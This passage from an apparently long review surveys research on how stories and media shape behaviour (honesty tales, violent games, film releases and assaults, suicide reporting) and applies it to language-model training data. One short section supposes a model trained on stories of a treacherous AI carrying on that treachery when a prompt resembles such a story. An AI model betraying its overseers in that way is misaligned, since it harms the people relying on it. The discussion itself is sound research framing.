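The researchers had expected all three honesty stories to reduce lying, but only the one about Washington did. The story in which a wolf eats the boy who lied had no detectable effect. Among children who peeked, the odds of lying were about a third as high for those who had heard the Washington story as for those who had heard the unrelated story. The researchers called the effect modest and put the drop in lying at about 18%.

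In a second experiment, another 60 children heard a version in which George lies about the tree, and his father finds out, takes away his axe and says he is disappointed. These children lied about as often as those who had heard the unrelated story. Lee and colleagues concluded that praising honesty works better than warning against lies.

The new version, however, changed both George's behaviour and his father's response, with George lying and being punished instead of telling the truth and being praised. Children who copied George and ignored his father would produce the same results. Victoria Talwar, one of the researchers, partly recognised this in the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Tales With Positive Outcomes Motivate Kids to Be Honest*, where she attributes the original story's success both to its happy outcome and to its demonstration of the desired behaviour. A version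 in which George confesses but gets no praise would help separate these explanations.

The instructions also differed. After the original Washington story, the experimenter asked the children to be like George and tell the truth. After the other two honesty stories, she asked them not to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy. The second experiment apparently kept the request to be like George even though its version of the story made him a liar, which may have confused some children. The researchers also did not report a direct comparison between the two Washington stories. They compared each with the unrelated story, and finding a significant difference in one comparison but not the other does not establish that the two stories had different effects. Each story was read to about 60 children, and only those who peeked could lie about it, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies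 on it.

### Children who miss the lesson

Unlike the Washington story, educational television for young children often shows characters quarrelling and behaving badly before they make up at the end. Ostrov, Gentile and Mullins (2013), in *Evaluating the effect of educational media exposure on aggression in early childhood*, suspected that preschoolers learn the quarrel but miss the reconciliation. An earlier study of 78 preschoolers, by Ostrov, Gentile and Crick, had linked educational programmes to later relational aggression, or hurting people through their relationships, for instance by shutting a child out of a game or threatening to end a friendship.

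In the new study, parents estimated how many hours their children spent with television, films and games, and how educational these were. Observers watched each child for 80 minutes in the autumn and again in the spring, and teachers also rated the children. More educational viewing was associated with a larger increase in relational aggression in both the observations and the teachers' ratings, but not with any change in physical aggression. Parents' reports showed the same pattern more than two years later.

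The evidence is thin, because only 38 children remained in the main analysis and 27 families in the follow-up. Before adjustment for age, sex, family background and earlier aggression, educational viewing correlated with relational aggression at 0.21 in the observers' spring records and only 0.01 in the teachers' spring ratings, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Ostrov and colleagues did not assign the children anything to watch, and they acknowledge that children who watched a lot may also have had less help from their parents in getting along with others.

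Better evidence supports one part of their explanation, that young children don't grasp the lesson. Mares and Acosta (2008) showed kindergarten children an episode of *Clifford the Big Red Dog*, and only 19% could identify its moral. Gentile, quoted by Iowa State University (2013), says that children between two and five don't usually understand how the beginning of a story relates to its end. An episode about friendship may mostly show such a child how to be unkind. Consistent with this, a 2005 meta-analysis by Mares and Woodard found that programmes showing kind behaviour had large benefits, but those in which characters resolved aggression kindly caused problems.

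Parents might be able to help children connect a quarrel to its resolution. In a 1999 study by Nathanson, children whose parents talked to them about why television violence was wrong, or restricted what they watched, reported less aggressive tendencies. Ostrov and colleagues recommend that parents explain the connection, and warn that a parent who watches in silence may seem to approve of the quarrel. A parent can comment while the child is still watching the unkind act, whereas the resolution comes only at the end of the episode.

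### Where the moral comes in a training text

The experiments with children suggest that a developer may not be able to make a story about a treacherous AI safe by adding an ending in which engineers catch the AI and everyone regrets its conduct. The reason would have to differ from the one for children, since many language models can easily state the moral of a children's story. A model in training predicts each word only from the words before it, so the ending cannot change the score on the words that describe the betrayal. The model also learns from the ending, so it might come to expect that treacherous AIs get caught but still continue with treachery whenever a prompt resembles the middle of the story.

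If this is right, condemning the betrayal before it appears in the text would work better than placing the same condemnation afterward, and a story in which an AI behaves well would work better than either. Tests of reframed training text would have to measure how the model acts in such a situation, not just whether it can state the moral.

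## Laboratory experiments on violent games and the theory of priming

Most of the experiments described so far measured what people did within minutes of seeing violence. A viewer who acts aggressively at that point may have learned something lasting, or may just have violence on their mind for a while. Psychologists often discuss this difference in terms of the General Aggression Model, a theory they have frequently tested with video games.

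In *Human Aggression*, Anderson and Bushman (2002) built the theory from five older ones, including Bandura's. They define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm. A robbery counts even if the robber only wants the money, but a painful visit to the dentist doesn't.

### One encounter, step by step

The theory covers one encounter at a time. A person brings traits, beliefs, goals and habits to the encounter, and the situation adds influences such as an insult, a hot room, alcohol or a weapon in view. Anderson and Bushman think that provocation by another person may be the most important single cause of aggression.

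What a person is like and the situation they are in together affect their thoughts, feelings and physical arousal, each of which can affect the others. In a 1967 experiment by Berkowitz and LePage, angry participants behaved more aggressively with guns in the room than with badminton racquets and shuttlecocks. Anderson and Bushman attribute this to guns bringing aggressive thoughts to mind. Arousal can affect aggression even without violent content. For example, someone whose heart is still pounding from exercise may mistake the feeling for anger when insulted.

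The person then interprets what is happening, at first automatically. Suppose a stranger bumps into a woman at a crowded party. If she has been thinking aggressive thoughts, she will probably see the bump as an attack. If she has been thinking about how crowded the room is, she will probably see it as an accident. She will reconsider only if she has time and attention to spare, and if her first interpretation is important to her and unsatisfying. Otherwise she acts on impulse. Reconsidering won't always calm her down, because she may remember old grievances and get angrier. Whatever she does affects how the stranger responds, and that response is the starting point for the next encounter.

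### Priming and learning

A violent game could affect this sequence in two ways. The quicker one is priming, which briefly makes a person's existing thoughts or responses come more readily. Anderson and Bushman describe memory as a network in which "gun" is linked to concepts such as "shoot" and "hurt". Activating one concept also activates its neighbours, but the effect soon fades. Priming depends on existing links, so seeing a gun would not make a person think of harm if they had never connected the two. In a 2003 review, Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues attribute the short-term effects of media violence to priming, arousal and an automatic tendency to imitate.

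The slower way is to learn new scripts and beliefs. A script is a well-rehearsed idea of how people act in a kind of situation and how it unfolds. The psychologist Rowell Huesmann proposed that children learn aggressive scripts from violence in the media. A person in a quarrel picks a script that seems to fit and takes a role in it. Each rehearsal strengthens the links within the script and connects it to more of what the person knows, so more situations bring it to mind. Anderson and Bushman give the example of a child who has seen people on television use guns to settle several thousand disputes. The child may readily think of that solution without any recent reminder. Anderson and Bushman also expect an indirect effect, because a child who becomes more aggressive gets on worse with teachers and peaceful classmates and may spend more time with other aggressive children.

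Training a language model on text is closer to learning scripts, and putting a violent passage in its prompt is closer to priming. When researchers test people a few minutes after a game, they can't easily tell whether any effect comes from priming or from learning scripts.

The two routes lead to different predictions about age. Adults have had more time to build up aggressive scripts and beliefs that a violent film or game can prime, while children learn new scripts more easily. *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression* (Bushman and Huesmann, 2006) tested this by combining studies of television, films, games, music and comic books. As predicted, short-term effects were larger in adults and long-term effects were larger in children. The overall effects on aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts, angry feelings, arousal and helping were statistically significant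 but modest.

This is a better test than most, because the simple theory that violence breeds violence would not predict opposite age patterns. But researchers often test children and students differently, a problem that also affects Paik and Comstock's comparison of age groups. Unpublished experiments could also distort the comparison if researchers were more likely to shelve disappointing results from students than from children.

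Critics of the theory have an alternative called the Catalyst Model. *Lack of Evidence That Neural Empathic Responses Are Blunted in Excessive Users* describes it as the view that aggression comes mainly from biological factors and that violent games affect only its style. On this view, a violent teenager might copy a method of attack from a game, but the game would not have made the teenager violent. In Bandura's terms, the teenager would learn the act from the game but get none of the motivation from it.

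### The 2010 meta-analysis and the missing experiments

In 2010 Anderson and colleagues published a large meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, on violent video games. They found effects on aggressive thoughts, feelings and behaviour in both experiments and surveys. In experiments, the average correlation between playing a violent game and behaving aggressively soon afterwards was r = 0.21, which means that playing the game accounted for about 4% of the variation in aggressive behaviour. Huesmann thought the analysis was "nailing the coffin shut" on doubts that violent games increase aggression. Ferguson and Kilburn disagreed in *Much Ado About Nothing*, partly because several recent meta-analyses of outcomes closer to serious violence had found little evidence of a link.

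An average of published experiments is reliable only if they resemble the unpublished ones. Suppose ten laboratories test a game that has no effect, and one gets a positive result by luck. If only that laboratory publishes, readers will see one positive result and no failures, which is called publication bias. Anderson and colleagues checked for it with trim-and-fill, a method that looks for a lopsided pattern in the published results and adds imaginary studies to balance it. They found little bias. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated evidence for short-term effects of violent games on affect and behavior*, reanalysed the same literature with more methods and found a good deal of bias in the experiments on aggressive feelings and behaviour.

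One of their methods, the p-curve, uses only experiments with significant results. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the game has no effect. Suppose a thousand laboratories test a game with no effect. About 50 of them will get a significant result by chance, and their p-values will be spread evenly, with about ten below 0.01 and another ten between 0.04 and 0.05. If the game does have an effect, and each experiment is large enough to detect it 80% of the time, about three quarters of the significant results will have p-values below 0.01, and only about 3% will fall between 0.04 and 0.05.

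So the spread of p-values among the statistically significant results contains information about the size of the effect, however many failures went unpublished. An analyst estimates the effect size that best fits the observed spread. Joseph Hilgard, who led the reanalysis, wrote on his blog, Crystal Prison Zone, that the curve was generally flat for the experiments the 2010 team had rated as methodologically best. The p-curve estimate for aggressive behaviour was r = 0.08, compared with 0.18 from trim-and-fill.

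P-hacking, in which researchers drop awkward participants or try several measures until a result becomes significant, could also explain a flat curve. It tends to produce p-values just under 0.05, so if some researchers did this while studying a real effect, the p-curve would underestimate it. Using several methods, Hilgard and colleagues estimated the effect on behaviour at between 0.02 and 0.15. The lower estimate would account for about 0.04% of the variation.

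Hilgard and colleagues also challenged the claim that better experiments find larger effects. After correction, the experiments rated as best did not show larger effects than the others, but they did show more signs of bias. Hilgard suspects that the rating process discarded nearly all the non-significant results. The small size of the top-rated experiments is another reason for doubt. Four out of five had fewer than 140 participants, which is about the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 with a test that looks only for an increase. An effect of 0.08 would require about 960.

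Kepes, Bushman and Anderson (2017) replied in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern* with their own adjustments. They removed outliers, averaged the five most precise studies, and used a statistical model that assumes how likely null results are to be published. They accepted that "selective publishing seems to have adversely affected our cumulative knowledge" but concluded that estimates of the effects were probably only modestly too high. Hilgard answered that averaging the five most precise studies is unlikely to remove the bias. He also suspected their statistical model might correct too little, but called this a guess.

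The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kepes and colleagues' corrected estimate is about d = 0.30, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. That is roughly r = 0.15, the top of Hilgard's range. Both sides therefore accept that the published average is too high, but they disagree about whether the remaining effect is small or close to nothing. Bartholow, Cantor and colleagues, in *Screen Violence and Youth Behavior*, nevertheless cite the findings of the vast majority of laboratory experiments as part of their case for short-term harm, though a large majority of positive results is weak evidence when negative results are less likely to be published.

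### Games that differ in more than violence

Even a real difference in aggression between two groups of players might not come from violence. Experimenters have compared the shooting game *Doom* with *Myst*, a slow puzzle game, but *Doom* is also faster, and its players have to cope with enemies that keep killing them. A small 2011 study by Adachi and Willoughby suggested that competition explains the differences in aggression better than violence does, whereas Anderson and Carnagey (2009) had found that violence mattered. A 2014 series of studies by Przybylski and colleagues suggested that frustration with a game's controls could make people aggressive, whether or not the game was violent. The General Aggression Model allows for all of these explanations, since it includes frustration and arousal among the causes of aggression. A rise in aggression after *Doom* is therefore consistent with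 the model but doesn't show that the violent content caused it.

To check that violent and nonviolent games are otherwise similar, researchers often ask a small group to rate them beforehand on qualities such as difficulty. If the difficulty ratings do not differ significantly, they treat the games as equally difficult. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2017), in *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?*, object that a small group can easily miss a real difference. They make the same objection to critics who run a small experiment, find no significant effect of violence, and conclude that there is none. Statistically adjusting the results for difficulty or frustration removes too little of their influence if the ratings are imprecise, and removes part of the effect of violence if the violence itself caused the frustration.

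The 2025 study *Violent or competitive?* used text, videos and games to test whether violence or competition better explained cyber-aggression among adolescents. Violence was the main influence in all three media. Competition is therefore unlikely to explain every positive result, though texts, videos and games can each differ in many ways besides violence and competition.

A more direct solution is to modify a single game, changing only the feature being tested. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019) did this with *Doom II* in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*. (The digit ratio compares the lengths of two fingers and is supposed to indicate exposure to testosterone before birth. It didn't predict aggression either.) In the violent version, players killed aliens, which exploded in gore. In the other version, the aliens were silly-looking, lost and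 confused, and players sent them home with a device like a remote control. Both versions had the same controls and came in easy and hard forms. The enemies fought back only in the hard forms.

The participants were male students who came to the laboratory in pairs. Each wrote a short essay on abortion and then played one version of the game for 15 minutes. Afterwards, the researchers showed him a fake evaluation of his essay, supposedly by the other student, which gave it terrible marks and called it the stupidest thing the student had ever read. He then chose how long the other student would have to hold a fist in painfully cold water, from 0 to 80 seconds, though nobody actually had to do it.

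Students who had played the violent version assigned about 52 seconds on average, and those who had played the other version assigned about 49. The difference was not significant (d = 0.11, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.35), and neither was the effect of difficulty (d = 0.10). Students rated the violent version as much more violent (5.3 out of 7, compared with 2.2) and did not find it harder. The cold-water measure seems to have been sensitive to how students felt, because those who were more annoyed by the evaluation assigned more time (r = 0.33).

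The results were about 14 times more probable if violence had no effect than if it had the effect estimated in 2010, d = 0.43, which makes that estimate hard to believe for a game like this one. But they were only twice as probable under no effect as under Kepes and colleagues' lower estimate of 0.30, which is weak evidence. The theory could still be right if the effect it predicts is small.

The experiment also had weaknesses. The researchers recruited 446 students but could use the results of only 275, mostly because 114 of the others had guessed what the study was about. Of the 275, 29% chose the full 80 seconds, so a violent game could not have raised their scores further. The milder version may also have been violent enough to have some effect. But other conditions favoured finding an effect. The participants were 19 years old on average, and Bushman and Huesmann's account predicts larger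 short-term effects in adults than in children. Someone had also just insulted them, and Anderson and Bushman's theory gives provocation a central role.

Defenders of the theory also object to null results more generally. According to *Media effects research*, several recent papers suggest that most failed replications come from one small group of scholars and may reflect poor methods. Poor methods are a fair concern, but readers can check for them study by study. Hilgard and colleagues made this easier by registering their hypotheses and sample size before the experiment and publishing their data and modified games. Knowing who ran an experiment is less informative. For example, Bruce Bartholow, one of the researchers behind the *Doom II* experiment, also signed *Screen Violence and Youth Behavior*, which describes the evidence of short-term harm as compelling.

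### From fifteen minutes to years

A well-run experiment of this kind can show whether a short session with a violent game causes slightly nastier behaviour soon afterwards. The behaviour has to be mild, such as choosing a blast of noise, a dose of hot sauce or a spell in cold water for a stranger, because researchers may not let participants really hurt each other. Chang and Bushman (2019) studied behaviour closer to a real danger. They had pairs of children play *Minecraft* for 20 minutes in a version with swords, with guns or with no violence. They then left the children in a room with two real but disabled handguns in a drawer and counted the trigger pulls. They reported that violent games may make children more likely to play with a real gun. Hilgard questioned how they had handled extreme scores in another post on his blog, *Comment on Chang & Bushman (2019)*. A few children who pull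 the trigger many times can dominate the average, so the choice of whom to exclude matters a lot.

Even a reliable short-term effect would not show that years of playing change a person. The usual argument that they do is that small effects accumulate. Johannes (2022) describes one version, in which players leave each session aroused and angry and so come to feel angry regularly, and notes that many scholars find this implausible. A player might instead be a little irritable every evening after a game and back to normal every morning. Nor would the absence of a short-term effect show that years of playing have no effect. Bandura's children learned acts they didn't perform until someone offered them stickers, so players who behave normally after 15 minutes may still have learned something. Hilgard himself finds an effect of hundreds of hours of play over a year more plausible than an effect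 of one session, and did not dispute the correlations found in surveys.

Longer experiments are rare, and the label "long-term" can be misleading. Hasan, Bègue and colleagues described their work on violent games as "a long-term experimental study" in their paper's title, but the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) pointed out that it lasted three days. The participants also played again each day before the researchers tested them, so the study measured immediate effects repeatedly.

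Kühn, Kugler and colleagues thought that earlier results mostly reflected priming, so for *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (2018) they ran a much longer trial. For two months, one group of adults played the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* every day, another played the peaceful game *The Sims 3* every day, and a third played no game. The researchers tested aggression, empathy, impulsivity and mental health before the two months, straight after them and two months later, and found no significant changes. This is better evidence about lasting change than any 15-minute session. But Bushman and Huesmann argue that children learn new scripts more easily than adults do, so they would expect smaller long-term effects in the adults this trial tested.

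## Surveys that follow young people, and crime statistics

No researcher could make children play violent games for years, so evidence about lasting effects on them comes mostly from surveys. Researchers ask young people what they play and how often they fight, then ask the same people again months or years later. They check whether those who played more violent games became more aggressive than their first answers about fighting would predict. If aggressive children prefer violent games, they should already be aggressive in the first survey, and adjusting for that removes much of the difference. But adjusting can't rule out every other explanation. For example, an older brother who bullies a child might also bring the games home, and the bullying and the gaming could both increase over the following year.

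### The pooled surveys

*Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (Ferguson, 2015) combined 101 studies of children and adolescents and found a correlation of 0.06 between video games and aggression. It also found correlations of 0.04 with depressive symptoms and 0.03 with attention problems. Ferguson called all three minimal.

*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies, including only those that followed people over time and measured physical aggression. The studies covered more than 17,000 people, with average ages from nine to 19, over periods from three months to four years. The average effect was 0.106 after adjustment for earlier aggression, and 0.078 after adjustment for everything else the original researchers had measured as well. In Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games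 to Increased Aggression* (2018), Hull said it was clear that playing violent games is associated with later increases in physical aggression.

Two years later Drummond and colleagues found an average effect of 0.059 across 28 samples and concluded that the games have no meaningful long-term effect. The two averages are close, and each accounts for less than 1% of the variation in aggression. Drummond and colleagues criticized the earlier analysis for missing several studies and in some cases using larger effects than the original papers reported. But their main argument, based on comparing the average effect in different kinds of study, was that what remains of the effect comes from weak methods.

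| Kind of study | Samples | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised measure of aggression | 17 | 0.026 |
| No standardised measure | 11 | 0.113 |
| Independent ratings of how violent the games are | 12 | 0.028 |
| No independent ratings | 16 | 0.079 |

A standardised measure leaves less room for p-hacking. In the ten samples that followed at least three of six recommended practices, the average effect was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Papers that cited no research against their hypothesis also reported larger effects (0.114) than papers that cited some (0.032). Drummond and colleagues suspect that researchers' expectations influenced the results.

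These comparisons are suggestive, but the studies differ in many ways. The analysis of the ten best samples was exploratory, and Ferguson, one of its three authors, had also conducted the only two preregistered studies in the collection, both of which had null results. Researchers on the other side blame bad methods for the null results instead. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed a well-known null result by Przybylski and Weinstein from 2019. It argued that the original measures of aggression and game violence were poor and that the analysis had adjusted for too much, which can hide a real effect. With other measures and fewer adjustments, it found the usual link.

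Drummond and colleagues also tested whether small effects add up over time, as defenders of the theory often suggest. If so, effects should be larger in studies with longer gaps between surveys, but they were slightly smaller. Prescott and colleagues had found some sign that effects were larger with longer gaps, but only with a statistical model that assumes every study estimates the same effect, which is implausible for such varied studies. The test is limited, however, because a longer gap between surveys doesn't necessarily mean more time spent playing. A boy who plays violent games at 12 may have given them up by 13, and a survey at 16 would then mostly measure how well the effect of a past habit lasts.

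### How far the rival analyses agree

Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games*, argued that much of the conflict came from reporting only an average effect and whether it was statistically significant. An average of 0.06 could mean that the effect is about 0.06 everywhere, or that it is 0.20 in some settings and slightly below zero in others. They instead estimated how the true effects varied across studies and what share were above zero or some larger value. They found that the rival meta-analyses were largely consistent, with effects mostly in the harmful direction and almost always small. Even after correcting for publication bias, they estimated that about three quarters of the effects in Anderson and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis were above 0.10, but only a tenth were above 0.20.

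In *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence that violent video game content*, Drummond and Sauer argued that Mathur and VanderWeele treated the meta-analyses as equally rigorous and assumed that even tiny effects are real. Drummond and Sauer preferred the lower estimates that Hilgard and colleagues obtained in 2017 by correcting the experiments for bias, and pointed out that these agree closely with Ferguson's. They also noted that published experiments on extrasensory perception yield small, statistically significant effects too, yet hardly anyone takes those as evidence of psychic powers.

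The comparison with psychic research shows that flawed methods can produce a small positive average when there is no real effect. But it is less informative about games. Psychic powers would contradict much of what we know about the physical world, so error is by far the likelier explanation of those results. We have no comparable reason to doubt that a violent game slightly affects some of its players. A spread of effects across studies doesn't show that some children are more vulnerable than others, since the spread could come from the methods. Mathur and VanderWeele usefully showed that the two camps have similar numbers, but their analysis wasn't designed to test whether the games cause those results.

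### Differences between people and changes within a person

Most surveys of young people and games mix two kinds of comparison, comparing people with each other and comparing each person with themselves at another time. The two can give opposite results. For example, people who run regularly have lower resting heart rates than people who don't, but anyone's heart beats faster during a run. Surveys mix the two partly because researchers need at least three rounds of questions to separate them properly, and many have asked only twice.

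With enough rounds, they can estimate each teenager's usual level of aggression and of violent play, and study departures from it. The central equation is roughly:

aₜ = α × aₜ₋₁ + β × gₜ₋₁ + error

Here aₜ is how far a teenager's aggression in survey t is above or below that teenager's usual level, after allowing for changes in the whole group. The term gₜ₋₁ is the same quantity for playing violent games in the previous survey, and α describes how long an unusually aggressive spell lasts. If β is positive, teenagers who played violent games more than usual in one survey tended to be more aggressive than usual in the next. A stable trait, such as a lifelong taste for excitement, affects a teenager's usual levels and so drops out of the equation.

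Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, applied this method to 3,010 Czech adolescents, aged 11 to 16 at the start. They surveyed them four times at six-month intervals and asked them to name up to three games they played most. The researchers scored each game's violence from 0 to 5, mostly using ratings from Common Sense Media, which reviews media for parents, and used the score of each teenager's most violent game. Teenagers whose games were generally more violent tended to be more aggressive, with correlations of 0.24 for physical aggression and 0.12 for verbal aggression. When the researchers compared each teenager with their own usual level, they found no statistically significant effect of violent games on later aggression. The three estimates for physical aggression were −0.02, −0.08 and 0.06.

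Slightly more evidence pointed in the other direction, from aggression to violent gaming, but it was inconsistent. Teenagers who were unusually aggressive in the third survey played more violent games in the fourth, while those unusually aggressive in the first played less violent games in the second. The pandemic may have affected the early results.

These results count against a large effect over six months, but they are too imprecise to exclude a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the last estimate runs from −0.04 to 0.16, which includes the averages from the meta-analyses. Only 1,052 participants remained in the fourth survey, and the researchers did not ask participants how long they played.

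A study of adults found similar results. Greitemeyer (2019), in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, surveyed 980 Americans twice, six months apart. Those who played violent games more often reported more aggression at the time (r = 0.15), but how often they played did not significantly predict their later aggression. How often their friends played predicted it slightly (0.09). Greitemeyer concluded that aggression spreads from players to their friends. But the participants supplied all the information about their friends, and an aggressive person may overstate how aggressive other people are.

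Teng and Bushman reanalysed the Czech data in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026). They criticised the original study on six grounds, including its measures and the amount of missing data, and used simpler models with a different score for violent play. When they compared different teenagers, they found a strong positive link between violent play and aggression. But teenagers who played more violent games than was usual for them were later less aggressive than usual, and became somewhat worse at understanding other people's feelings.

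The negative result is hard to explain if violent games make players more aggressive. According to Lacko and colleagues, Teng and Bushman replied that a survey starting at age 11 begins after years of games have already had their effect, which then appears as a difference between persons. They also suggested that the negative result fits the theory of catharsis, which holds that violent fantasy lets people release their aggression, although Bushman has rejected that theory in earlier work.

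The midstream argument is partly reasonable, because if games had made a child more aggressive at the age of seven, the equation above would treat the change as part of the child's usual level. But the same difference between people would appear if aggressive children chose violent games. Lacko and colleagues add that if the midstream argument were right, the relation between games and aggression should differ between younger participants and older ones, who have played for longer, and neither team found that pattern.

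Studies that start earlier can help a little. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* linked parents' reports of violent television viewing in the preschool years to the aggression that boys reported 11 years later. This is the kind of early influence Teng and Bushman have in mind. However, parents who let a four-year-old watch violent programmes probably differ from other parents in many ways, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured.

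Lacko and colleagues also found apparent errors in Teng and Bushman's reanalysis. One participant's games had violence scores of 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the value in the reanalysis data was 4. The effect on understanding other people's feelings disappeared under a stricter version of the model, which was the better version by Teng and Bushman's own criteria. Lacko and colleagues concede that some of their own results depend on how they score violent play, though no version consistently supported the General Aggression Model.

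Lacko and colleagues' most serious charge is that the model risks becoming unfalsifiable. If its defenders can accept positive, zero and negative effects as support, no survey could count against it. This seems a fair criticism of how Teng and Bushman defended the model here, but it is less fair to the model in general, because Bushman and Huesmann derived predictions from it about children and adults that could have failed. The model doesn't specify how large the effect should be, at what age it should appear or how long it takes to build up. Lacko and colleagues ask its supporters to write these down as formal equations before collecting more data.

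### Violent films and assaults

All of these surveys rely on questionnaires about fairly mild behaviour. To study real violence, economists have used natural experiments, in which something outside the researchers' control changes what people are exposed to. Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, used the release dates of films. Between 1995 and 2004, the weekend audience for strongly violent films such as *Hannibal* ranged from almost nobody to 12 million Americans. If violent films quickly make people violent, police should record more assaults when one is popular.

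"Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?" compared cinema audiences with about 2.3 million assaults reported to 1,781 police agencies on weekend days. For every million people who saw a strongly violent film, assaults fell by 1.3% between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by 1.9% between midnight and 6 a.m. Mildly violent films such as *Spider-Man* had similar effects, and peaceful films had no significant effect. Violent films prevented roughly 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

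Rain could also explain the fall in assaults, because it sends people into cinemas and keeps them off the streets. Dahl and DellaVigna therefore adjusted for weather, season, holidays and large television audiences. They also estimated each weekend's audience from the audience a week later, since films lose viewers at a steady rate. A single wet Saturday has little effect on that estimate. The fall in assaults remained. Assaults did not rise on the following Monday and Tuesday or over the next three weeks, so they had not simply been delayed.

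Dahl and DellaVigna attribute the fall in assaults to people spending time at the cinema instead of elsewhere. People can't fight in the street while they are in a cinema, and violent films attract an unusual number of the young men most likely to fight. When the film ends, these men have spent the evening somewhere that doesn't serve alcohol. Assaults involving alcohol or drugs fell more than others, and the fall was larger among offenders just over the legal drinking age than among those just under it. The explanation also fits a finding by Rees and Schnepel, which Dahl and DellaVigna cite, that crime rises in towns that host college football games, where spectators do drink.

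Displacement also explains how the laboratory results and the crime figures could both be right. Suppose a group of young men would commit 20 assaults after an evening in a bar, 10 after a peaceful film and 12 after a violent one. A psychologist who assigns them to one film or the other will find that the violent film adds two assaults. An economist who observes them choosing the violent film over the bar will find eight fewer. Dahl and DellaVigna tried to separate the two effects. Strongly violent films attract more of the likely offenders than mildly violent ones do, so they should have reduced night-time assaults more, but they reduced them slightly less (1.9% against 2.1%). Dahl and DellaVigna attribute the difference to the violence making some viewers more aggressive, as in the laboratory. Their estimate of this effect depends on assumptions about who was in the audience, and the effect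 was smaller than that of keeping people out of bars.

The crime data did not cover the largest American cities, and the method can detect only effects that appear within hours or weeks. If years of violent films slowly made a whole generation more violent, assaults would be higher on every weekend, whatever was showing, so comparing weekends would not reveal the effect.

### The American Psychological Association's two statements

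Much of the public argument has been about how far findings on mild aggression apply to violence. In August 2015 the American Psychological Association (APA) adopted a resolution that linked violent games to aggression. PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* quotes the chair of the APA's task force, who called the link one of the best established in the field, and the task force's report, which described violent games as one risk factor among several. The task force did not find enough evidence to link the games to criminal violence. The APA (2015) also urged the industry to design games suited to players' ages.

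According to a critic's article on KQED, *Stop blaming video games for mass killings*, more than 230 scholars wrote to the association asking it to stop issuing such statements. In *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*, Ferguson, Copenhaver and Markey (2020) had difficulty reproducing the meta-analysis behind the resolution because the task force had included some studies that seemed to have no relevant data and left out many that did. In their own meta-analysis, the link with aggressive behaviour was negligible.

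The association reviewed the resolution in 2020, after journalists and politicians had cited it as evidence that games cause mass shootings, as GamesIndustry.biz reported in *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*. It kept the claim about aggression but made it more specific. Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say* quotes the new wording, which describes a "small, reliable association" with outcomes such as yelling and pushing. The association's president added that attributing violence to games was not scientifically sound. So the association's position changed less between 2015 and 2020 than many headlines implied. The word "reliable" fits the pooled averages, which keep coming out above zero. The Czech dispute left open whether the games cause the yelling and pushing.

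### Arguing from a tiny average

The argument that violent text will corrupt a language model because violent media corrupt children relies on a correlation of about 0.06, which may not reflect any effect of the media. That is too little evidence to justify deleting large amounts of training text, but it also doesn't show that such text is harmless to a model. The size of a correlation depends on how much other influences vary, and teenagers also differ in their genes, parents, friends and schools. Two language models can be identical except for their training text, so an influence that accounts for less than 1% of the differences among teenagers could account for most of the difference between the models.

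Part of the correlation across teenagers may also arise because aggressive teenagers choose violent games. This can't happen in pretraining, since a model does not choose its documents. If choice explains most of the correlation, the surveys contain very little evidence about how the material itself affects teenagers or language models.

Displacement is easier to apply to language models. A developer who deletes violent stories but keeps the total amount of training text the same must replace them with other text. The result will depend on the new text as well as on the deleted stories, much as a violent film's effect on assaults depended on what its audience would otherwise have done that evening.

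## Suicide reporting: harmful and protective ways of telling the same event

Dahl and DellaVigna could count assaults, but they knew little about each film beyond how violent it was. Researchers who study news reports of suicide have better records of both the text and the outcome. Official statistics give the date and region of each death. Coders can reread a newspaper article years later and record whether it described a death or a recovery, quoted an expert, or printed a helpline number. This is the strongest evidence that the way a story is told matters, because no other human evidence on depictions of harm combines such a serious outcome with such a detailed record of the text. But editors decide what to print, and researchers can rarely tell whether the people who died had read the coverage.

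### The Werther effect

Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) ends with its hero's suicide, and reports at the time described young men across Europe following his example. The *Werther effect*, a rise in suicides after some media portrayals, is named after the book. *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (Phillips, 1974) found that suicides in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 1968 increased just after newspapers publicised a suicide. The increase was larger when the story received more publicity, and occurred mainly in the area where it ran. A recession or a bad winter could also raise the number of suicides, but probably not mainly in the places where newspapers had run the story.

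Many later studies did not find the effect. Steven Stack's analysis of 55 studies found it in only 36% of them. Such a count ignores the size of each result, and a small study can easily miss a real increase. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) instead pooled the results of the 20 studies with the better methods, all of which compared deaths before and after factual reports.

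Suicides rose by 13% after reports of a celebrity's suicide, typically measured over four weeks (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, 14 studies). When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, 11 studies). General reporting, which includes every kind of article about suicide, had no detectable association with deaths (a 0.2% change per additional article).

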